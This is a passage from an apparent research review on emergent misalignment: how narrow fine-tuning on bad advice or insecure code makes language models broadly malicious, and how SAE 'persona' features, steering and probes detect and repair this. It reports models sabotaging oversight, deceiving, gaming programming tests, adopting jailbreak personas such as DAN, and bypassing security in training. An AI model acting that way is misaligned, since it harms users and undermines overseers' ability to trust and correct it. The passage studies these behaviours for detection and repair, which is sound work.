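False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a monitor checks them at every step. If the false alarm rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, about 40% of honest 50-step runs would set off at least one alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

A probe with these error rates could still be used to select prompts for a more intensive check. In the example, it would send about 1% of prompts to a second monitor and miss one defection in 100. If the second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about one in 11 of the remaining alarms would be real, and people would have about 1,100 cases to review instead of all ten million prompts. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the probe and the second monitor may well misclassify the same conversations.

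## Finding the features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. They adapted the examples from the insecure code that Hubinger and colleagues had used to train their sleeper agents. The model also began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, mention models trained this way that fantasised about world domination or chose Hitler as an ideal dinner guest.

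According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. So insecure code alone isn't enough, and what the answers imply about the assistant giving them also seems to matter.

Wang and colleagues then found that the training data didn't have to be code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice.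 When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

The researchers measured misalignment with 44 open-ended prompts from Betley and colleagues. A second model graded the answers and counted those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The puzzle is why training a model to give bad advice about cars made it generally malicious. Training must have changed something broader than the model's answers about cars, and Wang and colleagues hoped to find it in the activations.

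Their experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that this broader tendency was already in the model. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each answer, so it has much less to imitate than when it is fine-tuned on complete answers. Versions of OpenAI's o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes took on a different character from ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

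### Comparing the model before and after

Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after further training. They began with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on middle-layer activations from the base version of GPT-4o, before OpenAI made it into a chat assistant. The activations came from 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The researchers guessed that the representations behind the surprising behaviour had formed during pre-training, so an SAE trained on the base model ought to include them.

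Next they ran the chat model on the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They averaged each feature's activation over the prompts and all their tokens, leaving out the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The change in feature i is

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average fᵢ before)

They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the features from the largest increase, #1, downward. They kept the first 1,000, or about one feature in 2,100.

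A large increase doesn't make a feature important. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later sorted the features that changed most in four other models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Most had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 1,000 candidates by steering. They added each feature's direction, scaled to 0.4 times the length of a typical activation, to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token. They then tried the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature they used the highest strength within the 10% limit on incoherent answers, and they kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Finally, they steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with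 each of these features, under the same limit, and all ten reduced misalignment.

This procedure needs prompts that already bring out the bad behaviour. To partially test whether it could work without them, the researchers repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. In the new ranking, the most important feature came 58th, and the next three in importance came between 45th and 73rd. But the steering tests would still have required a way to measure the behaviour.

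### The toxic persona

The ten features, with the texts that activate them most, are:

| Feature | Typical texts |
|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
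| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many series |
| #401, miscellaneous fiction | Mixed narrative texts |
| #249, understatement | Stories that play down what happens |
| #269, scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Nine other features increased more than #10, but none of them steered the model towards misalignment as strongly.

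Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona". In web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen joking about the people they had shot at. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. It responds especially to those that describe a character for the model to play. The feature's highest activation on a prompt separated these role-playing jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 96%, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 93%. The feature's direction is also closest to the directions that make GPT-4o write words about killing and attacks.

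Steering GPT-4o along this direction made its answers misaligned, and stronger steering made them more so. When asked, the steered model answered that it would wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. It sounded like a comically evil character, which supports the label. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that the reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. At strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly, and OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

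The other features produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while the feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models on a wider range of misbehaviour, no model's pattern matched that of any single feature. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement. A model trained on bad advice therefore probably combines several of these features.

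To find out why training would strengthen the toxic persona feature, the researchers added its direction to the original model and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature alone therefore makes wrong answers more likely, so training on those answers directly favors strengthening it.

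This suggests how a narrow task can have a broad effect. During pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Such characters give bad advice, so making them more active helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. But they also say and do other bad things, which the model picks up too.

The procedure can find other features when the misbehaviour is different. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as changing the tests that the code must pass. The model scored 0% on the usual measure of misalignment but became more deceptive on other tests. In a preliminary comparison of this model's activations, they found a feature for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Adding either feature to the original GPT-4o raised its scores on all three tests, which covered false claims about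 using tools, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. Adding the toxic persona feature raised only the scores for sabotage and invented facts.

### What steering in both directions shows

Adding the toxic persona direction can make a model misbehave, and subtracting it is enough to stop a misaligned model from misbehaving. Together with the increase after fine-tuning, these results are much better evidence than a correlation. They still don't show that the toxic persona is the cause of emergent misalignment, because it could be one of several features that would each have the same effect.

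Negative steering could suppress misbehaviour even if the subtracted feature did not cause it. Ablation removes only as much of a feature as is present, but negative steering subtracts a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the feature is active. It can therefore push the activations to values they would never normally take.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Adding back several of them realigned the misaligned models. The most effective was #−1, whose activation had fallen the most. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence stayed below 1%.

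This feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is most active on the marker that begins each of the assistant's messages, and on web pages that explain things in a tone like ChatGPT's. Steering the model towards it produces clear, practical answers, and steering away from it produces abstract, whimsical ones. The feature may well be part of the mechanism behind emergent misalignment, since training on bad advice seems to weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen others.

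But many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model did little to make the original model misbehave when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. Another possibility is that the protective features are redundant, so subtracting one has little effect while the rest remain. Either way, finding a feature that suppresses misalignment doesn't identify the cause. For example, one of the ten best features for repair responds to notices of tragic news, and reduced activation of that feature is unlikely to have caused the misalignment.

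A more direct test is to stop the suspected features from increasing during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose features that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the fine-tuning objective. For a feature that drives misalignment, the penalty is

λ × (activation now − activation in the original model)²

whenever the first activation is larger, and zero otherwise. There is a matching penalty for protective features that fall. The number λ sets how strongly training resists the change.

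The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice. Blocking them reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fine-tuning tasks, while the models still learned to give the bad advice nearly as often as they did without blocking. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers measured these effects on prompts they hadn't used to choose the features. This avoids a weakness in the original study, which used the same 44 prompts for both.

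This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because it shows that fine-tuning normally relies on these features to produce the broad change. However, misalignment came back with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers instead, a risk that also applies to concept ablation fine-tuning. So the blocked features seem to be the easiest way for fine-tuning to produce misalignment, but not the only way.

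### Open-weight models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the original analysis and have looked for similar features in models they can download. Arditi and Chen were already doing this in May 2025, before they learned of OpenAI's work. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and trained their own SAEs, with about 131,000 features each.

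Their comparison was simpler than OpenAI's. They computed the average activation at the last token before the assistant's answer for both the original and the fine-tuned model, and subtracted one average from the other. They then looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to this difference. They picked ten that seemed relevant from the top 200 in each model, partly by reading the texts that activated them and partly by steering.

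Arditi and Chen's results were much like OpenAI's. One Llama feature was active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model express eagerness to cause destruction. Others concerned psychological manipulation, extremist boasting and doing the opposite of what one is told. In Qwen they found features for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains. The top-ranked features were mostly the same across training runs. When a reader asked about this, Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model three times, and 145 features were in Llama's top 200 every time, including all ten they had picked. For Qwen the number was 158, but that included only five of the ten they had picked.

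They also ablated the ten features, which avoids the problem with subtraction. This reduced misaligned answers significantly in both models without making the answers less coherent. Some misalignment remained, so these features in a single layer are not the whole mechanism.

Arditi and Chen also found that many of the suspicious features increased after training on good medical advice too, although by less, which doesn't fit the persona account so neatly. They suggested, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning lets them increase slightly. A reader who had worked on the original discovery of emergent misalignment proposed that narrow fine-tuning makes a model somewhat worse at everything, including identifying what an assistant is supposed to do.

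Vetter and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two fine-tuned models instead of comparing one with the original. Both had trained on the same subject, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful answers. Whatever comes from fine-tuning on medicine in general should then mostly cancel out. They did this for medicine, law and security in four open models, using public SAEs, and chose about 30 features per model to steer. They applied the same 10% limit on incoherence:

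| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

These fine-tuning rates are the highest for any of the three subjects. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives lower rates for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%). By those figures, steering had a slightly higher rate than fine-tuning in Llama as well.

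Gemma 3's strongest feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It activates on attempts to talk the assistant into an "evil" mode, and steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The strongest features in Gemma 2 were more varied. One made the model say it wanted the whole world to worship it, and another made it state rules for how men and women should behave.

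As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of most-changed features. On average, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by their labels. Reading the labels therefore helped to find features that cause misalignment, although about four-fifths of the chosen features did not cause it.

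Suppressing features also reduced misalignment, but often different features worked best. Subtracting Gemma 2's feature for megalomania brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects, while the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to repair it across subjects. Adding back features whose activation had fallen was about as effective. For example, adding back a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment of Gemma 2's medical model from 27.5% to 1.3%. The difference between the best features for causing and removing misalignment suggests that no single feature is responsible for it.

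*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also attributes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models to a persona direction and reports that the direction is causal. Several groups have now found good evidence, in several model families, that directions like these can control the behaviour.

### Whether the features represent personas

It's less clear that "persona" is the right description. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that the usual way of labelling features, by the texts that activate them most, can be misleading. In two small models, they studied features whose top texts were statements by an AI about being an AI. Steering with these features also brought out a contemplative voice in one model and a habit of speaking as "we" in the other. The labels described when the features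 were active but not these effects.

The toxic persona feature is better supported, because its effect under steering matches its label. But several of OpenAI's other features, such as those for miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative, don't obviously represent a character. They might work by making the model treat its answer as fiction, where bad advice has no consequences.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gives a rival account based on behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave answers that bunched near the top of the rating scale and differed markedly from those of base models told to play toxic characters. The two should have behaved alike if the training had simply given the models a toxic persona. The difference suggests that training may also damage a model's ability to represent distinct characters. The evidence doesn't rule out a role for persona features,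 since training could both strengthen one character and make the model worse at representing others.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had no safety training to erode. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers still made it about as misaligned as the standard version. With reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so safety training may offer some protection in that case.

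### Tracing the features to documents

If the features already exist before fine-tuning, pre-training must have produced them. Vetter and colleagues tried to find out what kind of writing the features came from. The companies behind the four models haven't published their pre-training data, so the researchers used one million web documents from an open collection, spread equally over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they averaged the feature's activation within each document and read the documents with the highest averages.

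Some features led to pages about villains, many of them fictional characters described on fan sites. Others led to writing about domination and coercion, including first-hand accounts of abuse. The documents for the sarcasm features shared a mocking or cynical tone but had no common subject, and for some of these features no topic made up more than a tenth of the top 1,000. A filter that removed harmful topics from pre-training data would leave most of these documents in.

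This method finds documents that activate a feature, but the model may not have learned the feature from those documents. For example, an account of abuse might activate a feature that the model learned almost entirely from novels. The direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pre-training and see whether the feature changes, but Vetter and colleagues didn't have the computing power to do this.

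They ran a test that needed fewer resources, fine-tuning the models on the documents. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models misaligned. For three of the features, they also turned the documents into question-answer pairs. A language model wrote a question for each document, and the document, cleaned of web clutter, served as the answer. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

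The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers, using each document only as a starting point. Training Gemma 3 on a thousand of these pairs produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Pairs based on one model's feature also caused misalignment in the other, and Gemma 2 reached 10.8% with pairs based on Gemma 3's jailbreak persona. These rates are well below those from training on bad medical advice, though that dataset was more than five times as large.

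The content of the documents mattered. When GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs from randomly chosen documents, Gemma 3's rate was only 4.0% at the same training settings. But content alone wasn't enough, because nearly the same material in its original human wording had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on flawed human writing, such as wrong answers to maths problems and insecure code from public projects. The resulting models gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time unless they had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona was not very active. Fine-tuning on correct human data had nearly the same effects, so the models had probably become worse in general rather than emergently misaligned.

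Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. Model-written pairs would do this well because they look like the assistant's own answers, whereas even a tidied web page still reads like a web page. But some other property of model-written text could also explain why it is effective. Having people write harmful answers to the same questions in the style of an assistant would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

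## What the persona features add to simpler checks and repairs

A developer could use the persona features to notice that training has gone wrong, to repair the model, or to explain what changed. Each of these jobs has a simpler alternative. Testing more answers or checking the training data might reveal the same problem, further training on good examples might repair the model, and subtracting one average activation from another might find similar directions without an SAE.

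### Warning that training has gone wrong

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned, including models trained on subtly wrong advice, which the researchers hadn't used to rank the features. They could also tell the two kinds apart accurately from activations on any one of their 44 test prompts, though less well on ordinary instructions. A behavioural test needs many answers and a grader, so a monitor that works from one prompt could take far fewer resources to run.

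The researchers then tested whether the feature increases before the misbehaviour is visible. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, always 6,000 in total:

| Bad examples | Share at which the feature clearly increases | Share at which misaligned answers appear | Misaligned answers when all the data is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% | About 18% |
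| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% | About 60% |

With 300 bad examples, the feature's activation had increased substantially, while the score for misaligned answers was still 0%. This is the best evidence that the feature can add information to a behavioural test.

The alarm is better understood as a sign of contaminated data than as an early warning in the usual sense. The experiment compares finished models trained on different mixtures, not successive stages of one training run. A model trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned, but its activations resembled those of misaligned models trained on more bad data. A developer checking for misalignment would count this as a false alarm, but one checking for bad data would not.

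More answers to the same prompts might have revealed misalignment. If one answer in 1,000 is misaligned, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and the grader's mistakes across that many answers could easily outnumber the real cases. If the model never gives misaligned answers to those prompts, collecting more answers will not help.

Better-chosen prompts are more promising. Wang and colleagues also used a wider set of 179 prompts covering particular kinds of misbehaviour. As the share of insecure code in the training data grew, the score on the insecure-code test rose above its baseline slightly before the scores on tests for broader misalignment. So a developer could get some advance notice by asking the model to write code and checking whether it is secure.

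Similarly, the GPT-4o version that learned to cheat at programming tasks scored 0% on the 44 prompts, although its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. The problem also showed up in the tests for deception. For example, the model sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of the scenarios that gave it the chance, compared with 22.9% for the comparison model. The researchers chose these tests because they suspected that cheating might lead to subtler misbehaviour. They could have noticed the feature's increased activity without suspecting this, but the increase alone wouldn't have told them what to look for.

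The simplest check for the mixing experiment is to read the training data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 contains five on average and has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. One of the subtly wrong answers recommends taking aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds, on the grounds that aspirin thins the blood. A language model with ordinary medical knowledge should be able to spot that error. Reading the data is less useful when nobody can judge whether the examples are correct, or when the model learns from a flawed automatic grader and there are no written answers to inspect.

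The persona feature can also help check training data. As described earlier, adding its direction to the original model makes wrong advice more likely and most correct advice less likely. Wang and colleagues used the size of this change to predict whether advice was wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 examples. This check would work before training, because it needs only the original model and the proposed data. But the researchers report no comparison with the obvious alternative of having a language model read and grade the same examples.

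With a reasoning model, a developer can also read the chain of thought, the text that the model writes before its answer. The phrase "bad boy persona" came from a chain of thought, and other models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers described themselves as "AntiGPT" or "edgy". A version of o3-mini was asked for quick ways to make money. It first wrote that it should not suggest anything illegal, then that it could play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak character that ignores OpenAI's rules. The list in its answer began with stealing valuables and hacking bank accounts.

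This evidence requires no SAE, and the character's name is easier to understand than a list of texts that activate a feature. But models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters in less than a tenth of their chains of thought, though substantially more often than the original model did. OpenAI also warns that chains of thought may not remain so informative, and GPT-4o doesn't write them.

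The feature clearly outperformed the original 44 prompts, but those prompts are a weak baseline. It hasn't been compared with what a developer could find by spending the same effort on targeted tests and a review of the data. Similar features could also raise false alarms on other models, since Arditi and Chen saw many of them increase in Llama and Qwen after training on good medical advice, although by less.

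### Repair with a few good examples

The simple method does best at repair. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, this time using correct examples, four at a time. They trained one version on secure code and the other on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault.

| Training steps | Examples seen | Misaligned after secure code (%) | Misaligned after health advice (%) |
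|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Elsewhere the paper gives 200 as the number of examples needed for full repair, still far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the problem.

The repair was less complete on the wider set of prompts, where every kind of misbehaviour decreased but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the broad misalignment without fully undoing what the model learned about code. Consistent with this, the toxic persona feature's activation decreased during training on health advice but stayed above its original level. The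 feature could serve as a check on this repair, though asking the model to write some code would reveal the same problem.

Steering with the assistant persona feature worked about as well, and it did so in all of the misaligned models. This was a harder test than the repair experiment, which used only the code model, because the models trained on bad advice started with much higher rates of misalignment. The comparison slightly favors the assistant feature, because the researchers chose it for how well it repaired these same models.

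Steering gave more uneven results in open models. Vetter and colleagues found that it worked most consistently on models trained on bad medical advice and less well on those trained on security. It also did not reduce the share of incoherent answers.

Steering takes effect at once, can be switched off, and leaves the weights unchanged. But someone must first train an SAE, find a suitable feature and choose a strength, and the developer must then modify the activations every time the model runs. Further training needs about a hundred correct examples, on almost any subject, and produces a model that runs without any such modification. A developer with this particular problem should almost certainly choose further training.

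Repairing emergent misalignment doesn't require the features, but that may not be true of other faults. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived standard safety training, and Wang and colleagues say their result applies to emergent misalignment, not to misaligned behaviour in general. There would be a better reason to steer if further training didn't remove the fault.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

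An explanation is harder to replace, because neither good examples nor more prompts reveal what changed inside the model. The simplest alternative is still an interpretability method. It takes the difference between the average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, as was done with other data to produce the sleeper-agent probe. This requires a few dozen pairs of answers and no SAE. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, uses 50 pairs and averages the activations within each answer before averaging over the pairs, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones.

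Such a direction can control the behaviour. Wang and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who computed one from a single misaligned model. Adding it to an aligned model made that model misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This suggests that fine-tuning on different subjects leads to much the same internal change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors made by subtraction can cause misalignment by themselves in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Moderate strengths had the most effect, and at higher strengths the answers degenerated. Adding the vectors at layers 24 and 25 caused almost no misalignment.

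Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, make the procedure more convenient. The user describes a character trait, such as being evil, and an automated process obtains answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes using these vectors to monitor a trait and to suppress it after fine-tuning causes unwanted changes. OpenAI suggests the same practical uses for its SAE features.

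So researchers can find a direction without an SAE that causes and removes misalignment, but an SAE might add detail. Subtraction gives one vector that contains every consistent difference between the two groups of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that its vector may also encode differences in content or style, so it doesn't treat the vector as a direct measure of misalignment. If the misaligned answers are also more sarcastic, for instance, the vector will include sarcasm.

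The SAE gave separate features for the toxic persona, sarcasm and understatement, and nobody had to think of sarcasm beforehand. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, but they first had to sort the answers into those kinds.

Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions, because the features immediately gave them hypotheses to test. This is useful testimony from people who tried both, but it isn't a measured comparison. It also leaves out the work of training the SAE, although a lab can reuse an SAE for many questions. Combining the two methods, as Arditi and Chen did, is perhaps the easiest way to get some of that detail when an SAE already exists.

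### How easy narrow fine-tuning is to read

Emergent misalignment may also be unusually easy to explain. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, to compare models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the change in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used two simple techniques to interpret the average change. They inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next, and they steered the fine-tuned model with it and looked at what the model wrote.

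The results often clearly reflected the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced text about tripling the risk to increase returns.

To measure how much this helped, the researchers gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been trained. The agent could also ask the models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training 91% of the time. An agent without the activation results did so 39% of the time, even with 50 questions. For three of the six emergently misaligned models in the collection, the activation results alone revealed bad training data or abnormal behaviour.

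This is a success for examining activations without an SAE. It is also a reason to be careful about OpenAI's result. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the shared subject of the training data even on unrelated text. In models trained on false facts, adding a tenth as much ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer identify the broad purpose on average. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

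Wang and colleagues' mixtures don't test this, because the correct and incorrect examples in each mixture were about the same subject, either code or health. They acknowledge that their setting was fairly easy in other ways, since the fine-tuning was brief and they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. In a realistic training process, with many subjects and goals, the persona features might be much harder to pick out from the other changes.

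The traces also explain less than the persona features do. Learning that a model's training was about risky investments doesn't explain why it gives malicious answers about other things. The toxic persona feature at least connects the training to those answers.

### From changes in activation to causes

OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) described a different way to choose which features to test. The original method tested only the features that had changed most, and these may not be the ones that matter. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation in their four models between how much a feature had increased and how strongly it could steer the model. The original method also needs two closely related models, one with the problem and one without.

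Attribution needs only the misbehaving model, provided it sometimes behaves well. The researchers collect prompts to which the model gives both good and bad answers. For each answer they estimate how much a feature's presence in the prompt made that answer more likely:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The loss is low when the answer is likely, and the vector g is the slope of the loss. The first bracket measures how the loss would change if the activation moved along d, and the second measures how far the activation lies along d compared with the average. A feature scores highly only if it is present in the activation and influences the loss.

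Suppose the activation along d is 3 and the average is 1. If the slope along d is −0.5 for the bad answer, its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the slope is 0.2 for the good answer, its attribution is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. The difference, 1.4, estimates how much the feature favoured the bad answer over the good one. The researchers average this difference over tokens and pairs, then steer with the 100 features that have the largest averages. Like attribution patching in the SHIFT experiment, the method assumes the slope is roughly constant, so steering is needed to check the estimates.

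Both answers follow the same prompt, so this calculation uses the same activations for each, and only the slopes differ. Subtracting average activations on the prompts would give exactly zero. Attribution can therefore find something in the model's state before it answers that this subtraction would miss, although researchers can still subtract activations taken from the answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The words most closely associated with the top features included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". They also tried it on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the method's top 100 features included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 chosen by change in activation, and the average effect was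 larger.

Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first in both studies. It was also the strongest at steering models towards each kind of misbehaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature. It activates most on heated political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory answers.

This supports the claim that SAEs can suggest explanations nobody would have proposed, since flattering a user's beliefs and fantasising about violence don't look like the same problem. It also complicates the persona account, because the strongest feature here seems to represent an extreme tone more than a particular character. But the experiment compared this method only with another way of choosing SAE features. Nobody has yet reported whether vectors made by subtracting the two sets of answers would steer the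 model equally well or point in similar directions.

Using attribution also weakens the case that the features can give an early warning. Attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain a problem only after somebody has found it.

### Use in real training decisions

There is little public evidence that a lab has changed a training run because of features like these. In June 2025 OpenAI said that its methods could be developed into an early-warning system. The attribution work presents two case studies and doesn't report that OpenAI trained any model differently as a result.

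Anthropic has come closer to using features routinely. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated process that flagged reinforcement learning transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, a feature for guilt about wrongdoing was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic was monitoring a real training process, which is more than OpenAI has reported, but the notes don't mention any change to the training that followed.

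Other uses have been in audits before release. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions a method that translates activations into ordinary language. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it showed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Such a finding could affect how far a lab trusts its test results, and perhaps whether it releases a model. Labs may also have acted on features without publishing this. Convincing evidence would be a training run in which a feature indicated a problem, the developers changed the data or the reward in response, and a second run without the change went wrong.

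## Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

Classifiers are much easier to compare than training runs. Researchers can train one probe on SAE features and another on raw activations, using the same labelled examples, and see which better predicts the labels of new examples.

Because an SAE probe doesn't use the error term, it should do slightly worse than an ordinary probe when there is plenty of clean data. It has a better chance of winning when the data is scarce or noisy. An ordinary probe fits thousands of weights, one for each entry of the activation vector, and some of them will reflect chance patterns in the training set. An SAE probe might need only about a dozen features. If one of these already represents the right concept, a few examples may be enough to find it, and the resulting rule should be more robust.

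### The test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as whether a place is in Manhattan, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and its public SAEs, with activations taken from layer 20 at the last token of each text.

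To build an SAE probe, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression on their principal components, a nearest-neighbour method (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees, and a small neural network.

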